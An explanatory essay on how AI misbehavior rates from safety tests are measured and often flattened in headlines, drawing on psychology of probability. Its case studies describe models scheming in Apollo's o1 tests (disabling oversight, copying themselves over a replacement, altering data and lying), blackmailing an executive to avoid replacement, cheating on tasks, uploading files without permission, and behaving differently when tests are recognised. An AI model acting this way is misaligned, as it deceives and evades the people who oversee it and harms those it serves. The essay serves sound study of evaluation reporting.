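# Reporting AI misbehavior rates so that one percent and fifty percent read differently

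## What a misbehavior rate is

AI developers and outside testers often run a model through the same test scenario many times and count how often it does something it should not. The share of trials in which this happens is the model's misbehavior rate. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, might each work as an email assistant in a simulated company. In every trial, one incoming message recommends replacing the assistant with a competitor's product. Model A hides that message from its user in 1 of 100 trials, while Model B hides it in 50 of 100.

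The headline "AI model misbehaves in safety test" is accurate for both results, so someone who sees only the headline cannot tell a model that almost always passes the message on from one that hides it about half the time. Flattening means treating different rates as the same yes-or-no fact. It can happen when a researcher writes the summary, when a journalist drops the number, or when a reader sees "1 percent" and remembers only that the model misbehaved. The practical question is which ways of writing a rate, in words, numbers or pictures, preserve the difference between small and large, and the answer depends partly on what the number counts.

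### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer, while a propensity evaluation measures how readily it does something it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system tends to do. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains.

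A single success can show that a model has a capability, and testers score capability tests accordingly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, covers both capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do). In the hacking challenges, which tested capability, Meta's testers gave each model 10 attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that real attackers also get more than one try. They treated honesty as a propensity and reported the average over 1,000 scenarios that pressed the models to contradict their own knowledge.

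If testers scored the two email assistants by the any-success rule over 100 trials, Model A and Model B would get the same mark, because each hid the message at least once. That mark is correct for a capability question, which asks whether a model can hide the message. Flattening means applying the same rule to a propensity question, which asks how often a model hides it.

(A string of failures is less conclusive than a success, even for capabilities. Meta's testers noticed that one model sometimes described a strategy for a hacking challenge without carrying it out, which may have lowered its score for reasons other than skill.)

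### From scenario to rate

A propensity evaluation starts with a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 such scenarios at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In one, an assistant picks out the workplace chat messages that a chief executive needs to see. One of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant, and nobody tells the assistant to suppress it.

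Testers then run the scenario. A run is one complete trial of a model, from its opening instructions to its last action. A single run is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can act differently in the same situation. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They also varied the scenarios, for example by changing whether the assistant faced replacement or whether humans would review its actions.

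Testers need a definition of misbehavior before they can count it. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote a separate one for each scenario, such as suppressing one particular message, so that nobody had to decide whether the model had behaved badly in some general sense. Such definitions still leave room for choice. For example, if the email assistant passes the message on but puts it at the bottom of a long digest, testers must decide whether that counts as suppressing it. Their decision could raise or lower Model A's rate without any change in the model.

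A judge then applies the definition to each run. The judge can be a person, but with thousands of runs it is usually another language model. Järviniemi and colleagues tried their model judges on sample runs, compared the verdicts with their own, and clarified the instructions until mistakes were rare. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier model judge flagged one behavior about twice as often as it should have.

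Even a good judge can distort a small rate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a model judge against human labels on 320 outputs. The judge caught about 85 percent of the outputs that people had marked misaligned and correctly cleared about 99 percent of the rest. Suppose the two email assistants had true rates of 1 and 50 percent, and a judge with the same error rates scored them. Model B would come out at about 43 percent, which is too low but supports much the same conclusion. Model A would come out at about 2 percent, double its true rate, because false alarms among its many clean runs would slightly outnumber the real cases the judge caught.

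The rate is then the number of runs in which the judge found misbehavior divided by the total number of runs. Some judges give scores instead of a yes or no, so testers have to choose a cutoff. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one cutoff to decide which responses are coherent enough to count and another to decide which of those are misaligned. Moving either cutoff changes the rate. The paper describes both as design choices, not properties of the behavior under study.

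The resulting percentage is also an estimate. One more run with misbehavior would have doubled Model A's rate but moved Model B's only from 50 to 51 percent. Testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of underlying rates compatible with the observed runs according to a stated statistical procedure. At the usual 95 percent level, if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the underlying rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, so a poor judge or an odd scenario can push the rate well outside it.

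Differences between rates need similar care. Järviniemi and colleagues compare a rise from 1 to 5 percent with a rise from 50 to 54 percent. Both are four percentage points, but the first makes the behavior five times as common, while the second hardly changes how common it is. They therefore measure changes in odds, the ratio of runs with the misbehavior to runs without it. Model A's odds are 1 to 99, and Model B's are 1 to 1.

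### The test rate, the deployment rate and the probability of harm

Even readers who notice a percentage may mistake what it measures. They may read "The model hid the message in 1 percent of runs" as "the model hides 1 percent of messages" or "there is a 1 percent chance of disaster". The first statement is about the misbehavior rate in a test scenario, the second is about the rate in deployment, and the third is about the probability of serious harm.

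The deployment rate is the share of real uses in which the misbehavior occurs. It can be far lower than the rate in a test, since testers often choose situations that make misbehavior likely. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare the two rates for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content 21 percent of the time on a set of challenging prompts, which the company had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, it did so in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, less than 1/300 of the test rate.

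Multiplying a test rate by a fixed factor does not give a reliable deployment rate. GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content on the challenging prompts, but it produced some in about 5 of every 100,000 replies in deployment. The challenging prompts were also poor at predicting the direction of change. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, they predicted the direction correctly only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

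Part of the gap comes from how testers build scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their first versions, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings. That is a reasonable way to study what makes misbehavior more or less likely, which was their aim, but it makes the absolute rates a poor forecast of everyday use. Test rates can also be too low. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models with misbehavior rates as low as 2.2 percent in standard tests had much higher rates, up to 59.3 percent, when the scenarios put them under pressure. Models can often tell a test from real use, which may change how they act. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real traffic, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the conventional test material as tests, against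 about 5 percent of the real traffic.

Developers can estimate a deployment rate more directly. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut the last reply, and had the new model write its own. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. For harassment by GPT-5.4, they forecast about 37 per 100,000 replies and later observed 63. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious failures could be rarer than that.

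The probability of a serious harm depends on much more than how often a model misbehaves. Suppose Model A hides a message at a real company. Serious harm follows only if the message matters and nobody notices in time that it is missing. A test of the model doesn't measure how likely either condition is. People can eventually count cases of common harms, but the gravest harms, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, have no past cases to count, so any probability is a judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the evidence is still insufficient to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities and propensities of today's models would scale into that kind of risk.

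### Frequencies and single events

The test rate and the deployment rate are both frequencies, obtained by repeating or observing an event many times and counting. Every frequency has a reference class, the set of situations over which it is counted. For Model A, the reference class is runs of that model in that email scenario with those instructions. For the ChatGPT figures, it is the traffic that remained after Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other exclusions.

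The probability of a single event has no such built-in class. The chance that Model A will hide a message at one particular firm next Tuesday is 1 percent if we count over test runs. It would probably be much lower if we counted over all the emails that Model A handles for all its customers, since few emails recommend replacing it. It might be higher if we counted only over firms that are about to replace it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this in 1949 as the problem of the reference class, which arises because one event belongs to many classes and each can give a different probability.

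Philosophers still disagree about how deep the problem goes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes Reichenbach's passage, argues that it is not really a problem, because probabilities are predictions that people construct, not facts about the event itself. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) examined nine conceptions of probability to find what risk means for a single person or case, and still found the idea "subtle and elusive". For someone writing about AI tests, both positions lead to much the same practice of naming the class along with the number.

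The choice of event matters as much as the choice of class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) discusses this for the European Union's AI law, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The probability could refer to harm in one interaction or in at least one interaction over a year. If a model causes some harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a year, harm is very unlikely in a given conversation but almost certain at some point in the year. Readers would form opposite impressions of the same model depending on which probability was reported.

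When there is nothing to count, assessors often express their judgment in words, which readers can also mistake for a frequency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing studies on how validly they measured properties linked to loss of control, and combined the scores into a finding of "weak plausibility". The paper warns that this phrase reflects the immaturity of the tests and should not be read as a finding that the risk is low.

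## How published rates appear in headlines and summaries

A misbehavior rate usually passes from the testers' report to the developer's summary, then to a journalist's article and an editor's headline. The test conditions can be lost along the way as easily as the number. The four cases below, from 2024 to 2026, illustrate flattening, but they were hand-picked and so do not measure how common it is.

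### OpenAI's o1 and the escape attempts

Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the evaluation organization Apollo Research tested the model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share. OpenAI (2024) published the results in o1's system card, the safety document released with the model. In most of the tests, Apollo told o1 to achieve a goal at all costs and then let it discover that its user or developer wanted something else. For example, o1 might be given the goal of protecting endangered species, then read that the company using it wanted short-term profits from mining and would shut it down if it did not cooperate. Apollo also ran versions that gave o1 a goal without telling it to succeed at all costs.

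| What o1 did | With the strong instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable its oversight | 5% | under 1% |
| Tried to copy itself over its replacement | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data to serve its own goal | 19% | 6% |
| Lied about altering the data when asked (share of the runs in which it had altered it) | 99% | 95% |

The two most alarming actions had the lowest rates. OpenAI noted that Apollo had built the scenarios to test whether o1 was able to scheme, so they may not have resembled typical use. "o1 can scheme" is a fair yes-or-no summary of what was mainly a capability test. Several outlets went further and described what o1 does or will do, which is a claim about propensity.

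The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* gives no indication of degree, but the article gives the rates of 5 and 2 percent right after its opening sentence. The first version did not explain that these rates came from runs with the strong instruction, and only hinted at it further down by quoting the rate of under 1 percent for disabling oversight without the instruction. The omission is easy to understand, because the article took its rates from the system card's list of results, and the card explains the instruction in a paragraph above that list. In an addendum dated December 6, the author explained that the rates depended on the instruction, added that o1 never tried to copy itself without it, and apologized. The author still argued that the results matter, because a person or company could easily give a model a similar instruction.

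The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* left out more information. "Will" suggests that o1 does this every time, but it tried to copy itself in 2 percent of runs. The article gives the 19 percent figure in its third paragraph and the 5 percent figure in its fourth. It gives no rate for the escape attempt in the headline and doesn't mention the strong instruction. BGR similarly reported the 19 and 99 percent figures but gave no rate for disabling oversight or for copying.

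Readers of such articles could easily think the large numbers refer to the most serious actions. The 99 percent figure is especially easy to misread because it covers only runs in which o1 had already misbehaved. In the data test, o1 both altered the data and lied about it in about 19 percent of all runs.

Other outlets kept the small numbers. RBC-Ukraine's *Unpredictable AI* gave both in the article, although its headline described ChatGPT as escaping control and the system card described only attempts. Futurism also gave both, and called 2 percent "a slim but meaningful proportion in software used by millions of people". Wide use is a good reason to take small rates seriously in general, but this 2 percent covers only runs in which Apollo had told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs and then shown it plans for its replacement. Few of o1's users are likely to have done both.

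A headline can also indicate how often a model misbehaves and still mislead. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s o1 Model Sure Tries to Deceive Humans a Lot* (2024) fits the rates in scenarios built to draw out deception, but it fits another result in the same system card much less well. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check about 100,000 answers by o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, to artificial ChatGPT prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17 percent as deceptive, some for fairly harmless reasons.

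Policy writing also obscured the rates found in tests from this period. In *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, Salib (2025) summarized two evaluations by writing that systems like GPT-4 and Claude "sometimes actively resist" human efforts to change their behavior. "Sometimes" could describe a model that resists in 1 percent of runs or in 50 percent.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic ran each model 100 times and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Qwen3-235B in 9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12 percent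 of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

For Claude Opus 4, "the model blackmails" is close to a correct description of what happened in the test, so leaving out the rate misleads readers only slightly, far less than leaving out the conditions. The emails in the test implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above the executive could be reached in time. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models, including Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

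Changing the conditions affected some models much more than others. In the main version, the models faced both a threat of replacement and a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. When Anthropic removed only the goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 percent of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 percent to zero. When it removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 percent.

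The finding first drew attention in May 2025, when Anthropic described an earlier version of the test in Claude Opus 4's system card. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", included one condition but omitted the rate and the fact that the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid removal. When Anthropic published the results for all 16 models in June, Fortune's headline gave an "up to 96% blackmail rate". That is more informative, but "up to" gives only the top of a range that began at zero, and four of the 16 models were at 15 percent or below.

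The highlights at the top of Anthropic's own post contain no numbers. They state that models from all developers resorted to harmful insider behavior "in at least some cases" when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. This keeps the most important condition, but it describes Claude Opus 4's 96 percent and Qwen3-235B's 9 percent in the same words. Someone who read only the highlights could well have guessed too low for Claude Opus 4, because leaving out the rates can make a large one look small as well as a small one look large.

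### Six cases without a rate

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in its models, along with a framework for tracking such cases. The Associated Press covered the disclosure in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), carried by ABC News. The article describes two of the six cases. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In the other, an agent uploaded files to the internet to obtain a citation, without asking the user. The article gives no rate for any of the six.

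A journalist may not have been able to give a rate. OpenAI found the cases during training or evaluation. A single case shows that the behavior can occur, but a rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of runs in which the model could have done the same thing and somebody would have noticed. The headline "OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior" would be accurate for six incidents in a thousand runs or six in a billion, although those rates are very different.

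The missing denominator matters more when someone infers a trend from the cases. ABC News quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that AI agents have become "more determined" to solve complex tasks by means that include deception and concealment. That may be true, but six incidents can't establish it. OpenAI could find more incidents just by running more tests or looking harder. Checking for a trend would require running the same test on older and newer models.

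### "Far less likely to cheat"

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced o1 and Claude Opus 4 with newer models, and the press was reporting a different kind of misbehavior called reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, includes a test for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

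The scores differ enormously. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent each, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 are about as far apart as the hypothetical email assistants A and B. (These scores do not show how the newer models would do in the o1 or blackmail scenarios, which tested other behaviors.)

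TechRadar's headline conveyed some of this difference. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are "far less likely to cheat" on complex tasks. The phrase contains no number, but readers couldn't take it to mean only that the models cheat. However, it doesn't specify whether they are less likely to cheat than their rivals or than their predecessors.

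Other outlets completed the comparison differently. The Ukrainian headline in InternetUA says the two companies' agents cheat much less than competitors, which matches the results it reports. The headline of a Taiwanese report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), says the cheating rate fell sharply to below 5 percent. It includes a number but presents a gap between companies as a fall over time. The body gives the rates of 0.8 and 4.1 percent but describes the worse performers' rates only as "double-digit", which covers everything from 10 to 99 percent and so hides how badly Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

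An article can report the right percentages but misstate what they are percentages of. Faisal put the 0.8 and 62.8 percent directly under the headline, where most readers will see them, but wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of "scenarios". There were only 25 scenarios, so the smallest possible share above zero is 4 percent, and 0.8 percent makes sense only as a share of runs. The distinction matters for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because cheating in 62.8 percent of scenarios could mean that it never cheated in the others.

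Readers may also assume that one model's score applies to all of its developer's models. Gray Swan lists far lower rates for two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 percent) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6 percent), than for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A headline from five months earlier, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), counts models instead of runs. Constantin reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Readers can tell from the headline that none of the five avoided cheating altogether, but the same wording would put GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash in one group.

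Whether one model is "far less likely to cheat" than another depends on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative results from another set of cheating tests, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. On Gray Swan's test, the two had the same score. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. A headline about how often a model cheats would therefore be more accurate if it named the test, or at least made clear that the rate came from one.

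### How often qualifications get lost

Researchers have counted exaggerations in health news, a related problem. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went beyond the paper's, stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper made, and conclusions about humans drawn from animal research.

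Between 33 and 40 percent of the press releases contained each kind, where it could apply. News stories tended to match the press release:

| Kind of exaggeration | News stories with it when the press release had it | News stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 86% | 10% |

This suggests that much of the exaggeration was present before journalists began to write, although the study was observational and cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage, so universities had little to gain from exaggerating.

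For AI tests, a developer's system card or blog post serves much the same purpose as a press release. The o1 case fits the pattern, since Transformer took its rates from the list of results and at first left out the instruction explained above the list. If AI coverage works like health coverage, developers could prevent some of this loss of detail by putting the rate and its main condition in the same sentence, so that journalists would have to cut one deliberately.

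Many people now read summaries written by AI models, which can also drop qualifications. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if, for example, it turned a result about the patients in one study into a statement about patients in general. A summary of an AI test would make the same mistake if it turned "Model A hid the message in 1 of 100 runs" into "Model A hides messages".

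Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, but developers have since released several more generations, so these rates may not apply to current models.

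Neither study counted how often a percentage disappears, and no comparable count seems to exist for news about AI safety tests. Researchers could adapt Sumner and colleagues' method fairly easily. They could collect every system card that reports a misbehavior rate, along with the developer's announcement and the resulting news stories, and record whether the announcement and each story include the rate and its main condition.

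## Why readers turn small probabilities into yes or no

Even readers who see a rate may not use it. Someone can read that Model A hid a message in 1 of 100 runs, remember the figure the next day, and still think of Model A as a model that hides messages. Psychologists have several explanations, four of which matter for reporting misbehavior rates. The experiments behind them were about money, electric shocks, accidents and illness, not AI, so their implications for AI reports are predictions.

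### "Some" and "none"

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people store a number both as an exact figure, such as "1 percent", and as a gist, the simple meaning they take from it, such as "it sometimes happens". When people decide, they tend to use the simplest gist that separates their options, and the simplest distinction is between some and none.

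Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 percent chose the certain option, while 78 percent of the second group chose the gamble. Psychologists call this reversal a framing effect.

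According to fuzzy-trace theory, the reversal happens because people ignore the numbers and compare what is left. In the first version, the certain option means "some people live" and the gamble means "some people live or nobody lives". People avoid the gamble because some people living is better than nobody living. In the second version, the choice is between "some people die" and "some people die or nobody dies", so the gamble looks better because it might mean nobody dies.

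The framing effect doesn't seem to come from calculating with the numbers, because removing them doesn't weaken it. Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, removed numerical information in the first of three experiments and still found the effect. *A new intuitionism*, Reyna's later review of the research, reports that the effect even grows without the numbers.

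Reliance on gist does not seem to come from an inability to handle quantities. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (Reyna and Ellis, 1994) tested preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders on framing problems. The younger children paid attention to the quantities and showed no framing effect. Other work on the theory suggests that people rely on gist more as they gain experience in a field. If that holds for AI, experts who read many safety reports could reduce rates to yes or no as readily as newcomers do.

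The framing effect has another possible explanation. Many people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which makes the certain option better than the gamble and a reasonable choice. This reading has good support, while there is less direct evidence that people rely on the contrast between some and none, as fuzzy-trace theory proposes. The theory is therefore a plausible but not established explanation of flattening.

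Suppose a third email assistant, Model C, hid the message in none of its 100 runs. Under the theory, the simplest gist for Model C is "it doesn't hide messages", while for both Model A, at 1 percent, and Model B, at 50 percent, it is "it sometimes hides messages". A reader who keeps only the gist would therefore group Model A with Model B and separate it from Model C, although Model A's observed rate is 49 percentage points from Model B's and only one point from Model C's. Models A and C could easily have the same underlying rate, because a model with an underlying rate of 1 percent has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without misbehaving.

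Readers who have to choose between Models A and B should do better. "Sometimes" describes both models, so the theory predicts that these readers will move to a finer gist, such as "less often" and "more often". But most people who read about a safety test don't face a choice like that, and are more likely to compare the model, without thinking about it, with one that behaves properly.

A number alone will probably not be enough in a report, because readers will reduce it to a gist. The writer would have to supply different gists for different rates. For example, the writer could report that Model A "almost always passed the message on, but hid it in 1 of 100 runs" and that Model B "hid the message about half the time, in 50 of 100 runs".

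### How much weight a small probability gets

People may also understand a probability and still give it too much or too little weight when they decide. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this with 25 graduate students. The students compared each gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of losing $200, with a series of certain amounts and chose which they preferred. The researchers used these choices to work out the certain gain or loss that each student considered equal to each gamble. The students received a flat fee and did not play the gambles for real.

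The results fitted a pattern that Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity. People react most to changes in probability near the two ends of the scale, where something goes from impossible to possible or from likely to certain, and least to changes in the middle. The researchers described the pattern with a formula that turns a probability, p, into a decision weight, w(p), which measures how much the outcome counts in a choice:

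w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, the students' median g was 0.69.

A 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.04, or four times the actual probability. Here p is 0.01. Raised to the power 0.69, 0.01 becomes about 0.042 and 0.99 becomes about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69, and dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives about 0.04. The same steps give a 50 percent chance a weight of about 0.45, a little less than the actual probability.

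| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.040 |
| 2% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.454 |
| 51% | 0.460 |
| 100% | 1 |

A 50 percent chance is 50 times as large as a 1 percent chance, but people give it only about 11 times as much weight. This shrinks the difference between Models A and B but doesn't erase it. Going from 0 to 1 percent adds about six times as much weight as going from 50 to 51 percent. The extra weight on the first percentage point resembles the line between some and none in fuzzy-trace theory, but here people still respond to the size of a probability above zero.

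The factor of 11 is only an illustration, because Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits well between 5 and 95 percent, and 1 percent is outside that range. Their students' choices show less compression. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, and a 50 percent chance as equivalent to a sure loss of $89, about 30 times as much.

People also differ greatly in how they treat probabilities near zero. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many participants bid nothing for coverage, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to matter. *Probability Neglect* (2002), an essay by the legal scholar Sunstein, reports that other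 participants in the insurance experiment offered far more than the coverage was worth on average. Readers who turn a small misbehavior rate into a yes or no may split in the same way. Some may take 1 percent to mean that Model A hides messages, and others that it effectively never does.

The students read their probabilities on a screen, but people who learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly often give rare events too little weight, as Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004. This happens partly because they may never see the rare event. Someone who watched 20 runs of Model A would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. People who have used a model for months without trouble may therefore dismiss a small published rate that alarms people who have only read about the model.

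If readers shrink the difference because of how they weight probabilities, more decimal places would not help, since readers already know the number. A report would have to state the comparison along with both rates: "Model B hid the message 50 percent of the time, 50 times as often as Model A, which hid it 1 percent of the time." Without the rates, "50 times as often" could also describe 0.5 and 0.01 percent.

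Weighting also predicts that readers will misjudge improvements. Sunstein describes the "certainty effect", in which people value a cut in risk from 1 percent to zero far more than a cut from 4 to 3 percent. A developer that cut a model's misbehavior rate from 1 percent to zero would get more credit than one that cut it from 50 to 40 percent, although the second cut would prevent ten times as many cases in the same number of runs.

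### Frightening outcomes

The weighting formula depends only on the probability and on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, so it would give a 1 percent chance of a fine the same weight as a 1 percent chance of pain. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people respond less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings.

In one of their studies, participants imagined an experiment that carried a risk of either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Different participants got different probabilities, and each stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein gives the median answers:

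| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty when it was nearly certain as when it was unlikely, but the same change in probability raised what they would pay to avoid the shock by less than one and a half times. Sunstein called this kind of reaction probability neglect, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is.

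Other researchers have not confirmed that emotion is the cause. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when the chance of winning was 1 percent, 70 percent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 psychology findings in many laboratories, gave the same choice to 7,218 people. This time 51 percent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock study. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper.

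*A shocking experiment* (2007) provides further evidence against a special effect of shocks. Its participants chose between lotteries that had real electric shocks as outcomes. Their decision weights were similar to those in earlier studies of monetary losses, so they were still responding to probability. Answers about the imagined shock may also have varied little with probability for a reason unrelated to fear. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability to get a rough value, but have no obvious way to multiply a shock or a kiss.

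Sunstein's own experiment was inconclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Half the students read a plain description of the cancer, and half read a gruesome one. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

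Emotion may affect worry more than it affects choices. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, the prices people would pay depended on the probabilities of gains and losses, but their reported worry hardly did. Similarly, a reader of an AI report could worry as much about a 1 percent rate of blackmail as about a 50 percent rate, and still choose the model with the lower rate.

If emotion does make readers overlook probability, the rate should affect them less as the behavior becomes more alarming. Readers might distinguish 1 from 50 percent fairly well for a model that cheats at tidying up files, but less well for one that blackmails an executive. A report would then need to describe alarming behavior in concrete terms that don't remind readers of a film scene. For example, "tried to replace its successor with a copy of itself in 2 percent of runs" would be better than "tried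 to escape". The plainer wording omits nothing that happened in the test, but softening it further would be a mistake because readers also need to know how serious the behavior is.

Long reassurances may not work. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely risk increased people's concern, even when the discussion was mostly credible assurances that the danger was tiny. Comparisons seem more promising, though not sufficient. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that usually does not. Outrage affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Explaining how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect, but only to about that of a 2,000-fold difference.

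### A number with nothing to compare it to

Readers may also ignore a rate because they can't tell whether it is high or low. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this a problem of evaluability. A number that is hard to judge by itself has little influence on people, but it can have a large influence when they see it next to another.

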